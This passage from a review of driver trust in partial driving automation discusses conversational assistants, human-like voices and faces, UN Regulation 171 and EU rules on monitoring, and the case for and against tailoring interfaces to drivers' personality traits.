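The conclusion about safety relies on studies of everyday driving that found no increase in crashes during hands-free calls. One likely reason is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving a larger gap or pausing the conversation at difficult moments. In a Level 2 car, the software controls the speed and the gap, so the driver can mainly compensate by pausing the conversation. The results from manual driving may therefore not apply to Level 2 driving.

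Some extra mental load could be welcome on a monotonous trip. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested Zoe, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4, in a real Level 3 prototype on a closed track in Australia. Forty people took a ride that lasted almost an hour and ended with seven dull three-minute laps. On the sixth lap, Zoe talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. Zoe did not talk to the other 15.

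Both groups had grown sleepier by the fifth lap. At the start of the seventh, the people who had talked to Zoe rated themselves more alert than before the conversation, and significantly more alert than the other group (p = 0.028). But they gave this rating only about a minute after the conversation ended, so the benefit may have been brief. The study also compared the conversation only with silence, not with another interruption such as a radio programme or a chime. Cockram and colleagues did not analyse how well people took over driving afterwards.

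In a simulator study by Mahajan and colleagues, a voice spoke to Level 3 drivers every three minutes. This reduced sleepiness, and a follow-up reported that drivers with the voice were 39% more likely to take over successfully. The voice played recorded messages, so a carmaker may not need a language model to get these benefits.

Cockram and colleagues instructed Zoe to pause if the driver seemed busy, but it began talking at a fixed place on the track, however sleepy the driver was. In interviews, some drivers complained that the conversation made it harder to concentrate on the road. This complaint was more common among those who hadn't become sleepier during the laps. An assistant that spoke only to drowsy drivers might therefore keep most of the benefit and annoy fewer people. It would also need to sound different from a takeover request, since one driver reached for the wheel when Zoe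 first spoke.

Neither study tested whether talking to an assistant changes trust in the car. In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) measured trust in the assistant instead. Forty people drove a simulator manually three times, once with no assistant, once with one that only made scripted remarks, and once with one that could also converse through ChatGPT. After events such as another car cutting in, an operator played the same sympathetic remarks through both assistants.

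With the ChatGPT assistant, drivers kept a steadier position in their lane and accelerated more evenly than in the other two drives. This is encouraging, although it doesn't show that they noticed hazards sooner. Their emotional trust in it averaged 3.77, compared with 2.63 for the scripted assistant. Cognitive trust, which concerns competence and dependability, hardly differed (4.82 and 4.64).

Conversation thus made people feel closer to the assistant but not think it much more dependable. Bond and colleagues did not vary the assistant's reliability, so they did not test whether people's trust matched it. In a Level 2 car, the important question would be whether feeling close to the assistant also makes drivers trust the automated steering more. Mercedes wants drivers to bond with its avatar, and a driver who does might find it harder to believe that the same car is about to follow the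 wrong lane markings.

### Human voices and faces

Designers have anthropomorphised automated cars, giving them human characteristics such as voices, names and faces, in the hope of raising trust. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust* combines results from 66 articles with 5,903 participants. The meta-analysis compares trust in human-like and other interfaces using the standardised mean difference, a measure similar to Cohen's d.

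The overall difference in trust was 0.04, which was not significant. It was 0.30 for human-like sound, such as a voice, and −0.48 for human-like visual features. If trust scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who heard a human-like voice would trust the car more than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time. For visual features, the figure would be about 37%. The near-zero average therefore seems to combine a positive effect of sound with a negative effect of visual features. However, the voice and face experiments may also have differed in other ways, such as the age of the participants, which could matter because human-like features tended to increase trust more among older people.

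The meta-analysis assumes that the public trusts automated vehicles too little, and it recommends voices over visual features for raising trust. That may be good advice for a robotaxi that people fear needlessly. But in a Level 2 car, a pleasant voice doesn't improve lane detection, so if it raises trust by 0.30 standard deviations, drivers like Tom become more overconfident. The studies measured the amount of trust, so they don't show how often participants became overconfident.

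### What the rules require

The most detailed rules for Level 2 interfaces are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations commission that manages international vehicle rules. The regulation governs the approval of cars with Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. It notes that drivers are more likely to supervise a system less the better it works, and it requires carmakers to take measures against over-reliance.

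Its original version requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, the car must ask the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The table shows the latest times allowed for a driver who looks away and doesn't respond.

| Time since looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
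|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | Intensify the request with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control | 433 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 600 m |

These limits are long compared with the second or two in which a Level 2 car can leave its lane. A driver can also restart the timer by looking back at the road. The carmaker decides how long that look must last, but the minimum is 0.2 seconds, and the driver in the San Antonio crash exceeded that with a look of 0.4 seconds. To address this, the regulation requires carmakers to deal with repeated short glances away, for instance with an immediate warning, but lets them choose the method.

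If a driver's inattention makes the car begin a safe stop more than once, the system must stay unavailable until the driver restarts the car. The Teslas in the IIHS trial locked drivers out after the first such event.

The rules on monitoring and warnings set the same limits for every driver and don't require tailoring to the individual. They allow some tailoring, because the times are maximums and a carmaker may skip stages of the warning sequence. A car could therefore warn Marta sooner because she has ignored earlier reminders, as Mueller and colleagues propose. But it could not let Ines look away for more than five seconds, even though her trust is well calibrated.

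The regulation also restricts how much information a car may withhold from a busy driver. The car must warn of limits it detects ahead, and must prioritise safety-relevant messages when several are due at once. Another clause requires messages that encourage drivers to understand what the system can do. This requirement is the closest to calibration, but it is much harder to test than a five-second limit.

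The United Nations (2025) gave notice of amendments to the text, and carmakers and regulators discussed more in 2026. One proposal from April, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would let cars not prompt drivers to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. Another, the *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026), includes stronger monitoring and warnings. If drivers no longer have to hold the wheel, the car depends more on its camera to detect whether they are paying attention.

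The European Union has required a distraction warning in all new cars, including those without automation, since July 2026. The car must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for more than 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Both limits are the same for every driver.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, cannot ban a car, but its ratings influence buyers. Its 2026 protocol rewards cars that link driver monitoring to their other safety systems, for example by making collision warnings more sensitive while the driver is distracted. This encourages carmakers to adapt those systems to the driver's current state, though not to lasting traits.

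The United States relies mostly on guidance. NHTSA's guidelines for built-in screens advise that a single glance last no more than 2 seconds and that a task take the driver's eyes off the road for no more than 12 seconds in total. Its advice on interfaces for driver assistance dates from 2016, and in 2024 Mueller and colleagues called it almost a decade out of date. In 2020, after the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to set standards for driver monitoring and require it in all new Level 2 cars, and it made a similar request after the BlueCruise crashes. IIHS has tried to fill the gap by introducing its own ratings of attention reminders and other safeguards in 2024.

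NHTSA also planned guidelines for voice interfaces, as the third phase of a programme it announced in 2010. According to Monk and colleagues, it had not published any by January 2026, when carmakers were already putting language models into their cars.

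## Interfaces that adapt to the driver's personality

A car could also adapt to its driver's personality. A generally anxious driver might get an explanation before every lane change, whether or not they feel anxious that day. A driver who trusts readily might get earlier warnings. The car would identify the trait from a questionnaire or from weeks of driving, then keep the setting for months.

The argument for such an interface has five premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

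1. Personality traits affect how much drivers rely on automation.
2. The effect is large enough to act on.
3. The car can learn a driver's traits.
4. An interface tailored to a trait corrects over-reliance or under-reliance.
5. The gain outweighs the costs.

### What researchers have proposed

Most interfaces that adapt to personality exist only as suggestions at the end of studies about something else. Li and colleagues found that more open students trusted a simulated Level 2 car less. They suggest varying the car's warnings or its reactions to emergencies by type of driver, to keep less open drivers from trusting the car too much and more open ones from trusting it too little. But the more open students also watched the road more, so reassuring them could make them worse at supervising the car.

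Tang and colleagues suggest more noticeable alerts for drivers who trust other people readily, and Avetisyan and colleagues propose a design for each of their three trust profiles, but neither team tested its proposals. In Avetisyan and colleagues' designs, the car would show believers its limits and show disbelievers what it is doing and why. For oscillators, whose trust follows recent events, it would drive more autonomously while they feel confident and happy, and prompt them to intervene more after a bad experience. Giving the car more control when drivers feel confident could do harm, because their confidence doesn't make the car more capable, as with Tom, who is confident at roadworks even though his car fails there one time in ten.

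The car's driving style could also match the person. In *The interplay of personality traits with drivers' gap acceptance*, Hensch, Beggiato and colleagues showed 121 people videos of a junction and asked which gaps in traffic they would use to turn. Sensation seekers accepted smaller gaps and agreeable people waited for larger ones, while the other four Big Five traits made no difference. Hensch and colleagues suggest that automated cars could offer a choice of driving styles, but they didn't test this. In a study by Peng and colleagues, cited by Nordhoff and Lehtonen, high sensation seekers rated an automated car's aggressive driving as natural and low sensation seekers did not. A style that feels natural can still leave a Level 2 driver too little room to react, since following one second closer at 120 km/h shortens the gap by 33 metres.

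The most ambitious proposal is *Persona-PhysioSync AV* (Giron, Sela and colleagues, 2024), a framework that would combine a person's traits with signals such as heart rate and facial expression, alert the person when engagement drops, and adjust how the car drives. The paper presents a plan for the system and leaves the alerts to future work.

Another argument for adapting interfaces to drivers concerns responsibility. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) argue that people can fairly be held responsible for an automated car only if it responds to their reasons and suits their abilities. Since abilities differ, some drivers may need more guidance than others. Eleven Dutch driving examiners told the project that monitoring automation takes extensive training and personal characteristics that not everybody has.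 Yet in the project's survey of 120 people, trust varied little with personality, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the value of personalised systems "still open for debate".

### Whether the effect is large enough

The evidence that traits affect reliance is thin, since the findings on openness conflict, neuroticism is only weakly linked to trust, and the studies that connect narrower dispositions to behaviour are small. Suppose, though, that a trait does correlate 0.2 with over-reliance. If both scores follow a bell curve, 1,000 drivers would divide like this:

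| Score on the trait | Drivers | Of these, among the 250 who over-rely most | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 250 | 84 | About a third |
| Middle half | 500 | 123 | About a quarter |
| Bottom quarter | 250 | 43 | About a sixth |

If the trait had no relation to over-reliance, a quarter of each group would be among the 250 most over-reliant drivers. A car that gave stricter warnings to the top quarter on the trait would reach 84 of the drivers who need them most and miss 166. It would also give them to 166 drivers who are not among the most over-reliant. This would classify 668 of the 1,000 drivers correctly, fewer than the 750 classified correctly by assuming that nobody belongs to the most over-reliant quarter.

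A weak predictor can still be worth using when acting on it does little harm. An earlier chime annoys some people but hurts nobody, and giving it to the quarter of drivers who score highest on the trait reaches more of the 250 most over-reliant drivers than giving it to 250 drivers at random. But the carmaker could reach all of them by giving the chime to everyone. Relaxing warnings for low scorers is harder to justify, because 43 of the most over-reliant drivers would then get fewer warnings than they do now.

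Nordhoff and Lehtonen similarly concluded from their nine-country survey that designing cars around customers' personalities may do little for trust and acceptance. Personality traits had standardised effects below 0.10 on the intention to use a Level 3 car, compared with 0.46 for social influence, which covered the pride and prestige of owning one.

A personality trait might hardly affect whether people want an automated car and still affect whether they watch the road. A weak effect on acceptance therefore doesn't rule out adapting interfaces to personality for safety, but that case still needs evidence that traits matter more for safety than for acceptance.

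Survey respondents rated two statements about not wanting to monitor the car and not wanting to stop another activity when it asked them to take over. More neurotic respondents were less willing to stay engaged (β = −0.23), although they also trusted the car less. This hints that a design meant to raise anxious drivers' trust would address the wrong problem, if the same pattern held on the road. However, a habit of agreeing with every statement would produce the same result.

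Despite their doubt, Nordhoff and Lehtonen advise carmakers to design for the needs of neurotic customers, especially in Brazil, where they say neuroticism affected trust most. But their results show a much stronger effect in China than in Brazil.

### Whether a car can learn a trait

The simplest way to learn a driver's personality traits is to ask. A short questionnaire takes a minute or two, but drivers who suspect that honest answers will lead to more warnings have a reason to answer dishonestly.

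Kimura, Yoshihara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Driver Personality Traits from On-Road Driving Data*, tried to infer psychological characteristics from driving instead. They analysed sensor recordings of steering, speed, acceleration and pedal use from 38 drives on public roads by 23 older people. The drivers also answered 18 questionnaire items about their driving style, such as impatience, and about what they find burdensome at the wheel. None of the items measured the Big Five. For each item, the researchers trained programs to predict whether a driver's score was high or low, and tested them only on drivers whose data had not been used in training.

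Kimura and colleagues scored the predictions by F1, averaged over the high and low groups, so guessing would give about 0.5. The best score was 0.784, for predicting how drivers prepare at traffic signals, followed by 0.725 for sensitivity to conditions inside the car. For confidence in one's driving skill and for methodical driving, no program did better than guessing.

Even the good scores are flattering, because Kimura and colleagues tried about 15 combinations of program and road data for each item. If 15 programs guessed independently about 23 people, the best of them would typically score around

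0.5 + 1.74 × √(0.25 / 23) = 0.68

where 1.74 is the average lead, in standard errors, of the best of 15 guesses. The real programs shared data, so the appropriate bar is somewhat lower, but only two of the 18 items clearly pass 0.68.

The method also requires every driver to take the same route, as Kimura and colleagues acknowledge. Partial automation would cause another problem. The programs were better at estimating scores on tests of attention and mental flexibility, but their two best estimates relied mainly on how quickly drivers moved the accelerator. A car can observe this only while someone drives by hand.

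Eye movements are another possible source of information about a driver's personality, and a camera can record them while the automation is on. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which eye movements predicted personality traits. But drivers also move their eyes to follow traffic, so a car would have to distinguish the effects of personality from those of the road.

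An imperfect estimate weakens an already weak link. Suppose the car's estimate correlates 0.5 with the real trait, and the trait correlates 0.2 with over-reliance. If the estimate has no other connection with over-reliance, the correlation between them is

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

In that case about 29% of the drivers whom the car flags would be in the most over-reliant quarter, compared with 25% by chance.

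### Whether tailoring corrects reliance

Even an accurate profile is useful only if different people need different interfaces. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this for warnings. Its two simulator experiments measured trust before, during and after drives with takeovers, and compared several warning designs.

Drivers trusted the system more when it asked them to monitor the road before asking them to take over than when it only asked them to take over. This supports giving every driver the two-step warning, which requires no personality profile. However, neuroticism had a significant effect on trust with a countdown warning compared with one that gave content. That is a reason to study whether more neurotic drivers need a different warning, although the finding concerns trust and doesn't show how well drivers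 took over.

In a simulator study, drivers' trust rose during the short-term interactions and had fallen four months later, but was still higher than before the experiment. Initial trust and the general propensity to trust automation influenced trust throughout. A carmaker could therefore learn something lasting from a driver's propensity to trust, but an interface based on how much the driver trusted the car in the first week could be wrong by the fourth month. The fall may not apply to owners, because they use the car every day and the participants did not.

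In *At Your Service*, Braun, Mainz and colleagues (2019) had drivers on real roads around Munich try a voice assistant matched to their personality. The assistant had four characters: a witty Friend, an approving Admirer, a caring Aunt and a neutral Butler. Each driver was assigned a character from their answers to a Big Five questionnaire, using a rule based on the preferences of 31 people. The rule gave many neurotic people the Aunt and very open ones the Friend. The 55 drivers, all BMW employees, made one trip with their assigned character and another with a plain default voice. An operator in the back seat played the assistant's recorded lines.

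Afterwards the drivers heard samples of all five voices and chose one to keep. Only 16 chose the character that the rule had assigned, while 27 chose the default and 12 chose a different character. Of the 28 who wanted a distinct character, 16 chose the assigned one, compared with the seven expected if they had picked at random among the four. But they had just driven with that character and had heard only samples of the others, which may have influenced their choice.

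Braun and colleagues report that drivers trusted and liked a personalised character more than the default if it matched their personality. They counted a character as matched if the driver chose it at the end, and people naturally give high ratings to the voice they go on to choose, so the result doesn't show that a personality match caused the trust. On a scale from −3 to 3, average trust was highest for the default, at 2.21, compared with 1.56 for the Butler, 1.07 for the Aunt and 0.00 for the Friend. The drivers were rating an assistant that answered questions and switched functions on, and the study did not measure how closely they watched the road.

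Matching an assistant's style more closely to the driver's personality could make over-reliance worse because, like a pleasant voice, it could raise trust without making the car's steering more reliable. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), which did not involve cars, people trusted an assistant more and were more willing to delegate to it when its style fitted their own extraversion and conscientiousness.

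Some of the drivers designers most want to reassure may not want an adaptive interface. Giron and colleagues describe a simulator study by Hartwich and colleagues in which people with little initial trust preferred a display that always showed the same information, while those with high trust were more comfortable with one that changed with the situation. Peter might find a display that keeps changing one more thing to worry about.

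### Wrong profiles, shared cars and unequal treatment

A wrong profile can go uncorrected. If the car misclassifies Ines as careless and warns her constantly, she may switch the system off, and the car then collects no evidence that would correct the mistake. If it misclassifies Tom as careful and warns him less, the error may be discovered only when he fails to react.

Many cars also have several drivers. When Marta's brother borrows her car, it has to recognise him, ask who he is, or treat him as Marta. Recognising him by face or voice is more intrusive than checking whether a driver's eyes are open. A hire car would have to start afresh with every customer or import a profile from elsewhere.

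Rules based on traits would also treat groups differently. Women score higher on neuroticism than men on average, so they would get an interface for anxious drivers more often, including many women who supervise the car well. The link between neuroticism and trust varied between countries, so a rule fitted to drivers in one country could be wrong for drivers in another.

### Privacy, persuasion and EU law

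A personality profile could interest insurers, employers and advertisers, and sensors can reveal more than the carmaker set out to learn. Kimura and colleagues' best estimate correlated 0.71 with scores on a test of how much people take in without moving their eyes, a test that other researchers have linked to crashes. A car that can estimate these scores can therefore produce information about its owner's fitness to drive. Giron and colleagues say their system must guarantee full privacy and encryption. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, but it doesn't limit how the company holding the key uses the data.

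The company may also want to persuade drivers to use its automation. Nordhoff and Lehtonen recommend advertising campaigns that build trust among neurotic people. A firm that sells driving assistance by subscription earns more if nervous customers keep using it, whether or not their caution is justified. Knowing each driver's personality would help it choose the message most likely to overcome that caution.

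The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers profiling, which it defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour, reliability or preferences. A personality score calculated from someone's driving fits this definition. The company needs a legal basis for the profiling, such as consent, and must tell the driver about it. If the driver objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop. Health data and biometric data used to identify a person have stronger protection. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. This might cover raising a driver's insurance premium, but probably not changing a chime.

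The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, meaning AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. This includes software that infers anxiety from a driver's face, but not drowsiness monitors, because fatigue counts as a physical state. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, so a delivery firm may not use it to check whether its drivers are cheerful.

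In a private car, the EU AI Act permits emotion recognition but generally classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Software that infers only traits such as openness and neuroticism is probably exempt from these rules, because traits are not emotions, but the GDPR still applies. The Act also bans scoring people by their personality if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, for instance if a lender used a score from the car against a loan applicant.

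### Watching what drivers do, or letting them choose

Mueller and colleagues propose that cars warn drivers sooner after repeated reminders. Such a car doesn't need information about why drivers look away, and it can return to its normal warning timing when they stop. If drivers' past glances away correlated 0.6 with their later over-reliance (an invented figure), 54% of those in the top quarter for looking away would also be in the most over-reliant quarter, compared with a third of those in the top quarter for the personality trait.

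The car can also learn what is normal for one driver without identifying a personality trait. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) describes tests with wearable sensors in a real Level 2 car. Models fitted to each driver classified that driver's awareness with 92.68% accuracy, compared with 54% for general models. However, the study had only four drivers, and each personal model needs labelled data from its driver first.

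Adapting the interface to the road needs even less personal information. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) set out to personalise takeover warnings. After two user studies, they recommended varying the warnings by situation. For example, drivers would get more time and a head-up display when nothing dangerous is happening but the surroundings are complex.

Adapting to observed behaviour has weaknesses too, because the car has no data on a new owner on the first day and must detect some risky behaviour before it can respond. A trait questionnaire could fill that gap for the first few drives, which is probably its most defensible use. Even then it could mislead, as early answers would have for the oscillators in Avetisyan and colleagues' study. Giving everyone standard warnings would avoid that mistake.

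If drivers choose how the assistant behaves, the car doesn't need to infer anything about them. Braun and colleagues favour starting with a neutral assistant and adjusting it gradually, partly through commands such as "stop being so nice all the time". They note that new users often leave settings alone as long as a system works, so the car may need to offer the choice. A driver's own preference is a better guide than a Big Five score to which voice to use or how much small talk to make, and a wrong choice is easy to undo.

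Letting drivers choose works less well for anything that affects safety. Sensation seekers, who accepted smaller gaps in Hensch and colleagues' study, might well choose a style that follows the car ahead too closely, so the carmaker would have to set a safe minimum distance. Attention reminders are even harder to leave to the driver. Marta thinks she is watching the road well enough, so she would probably choose the mildest setting.
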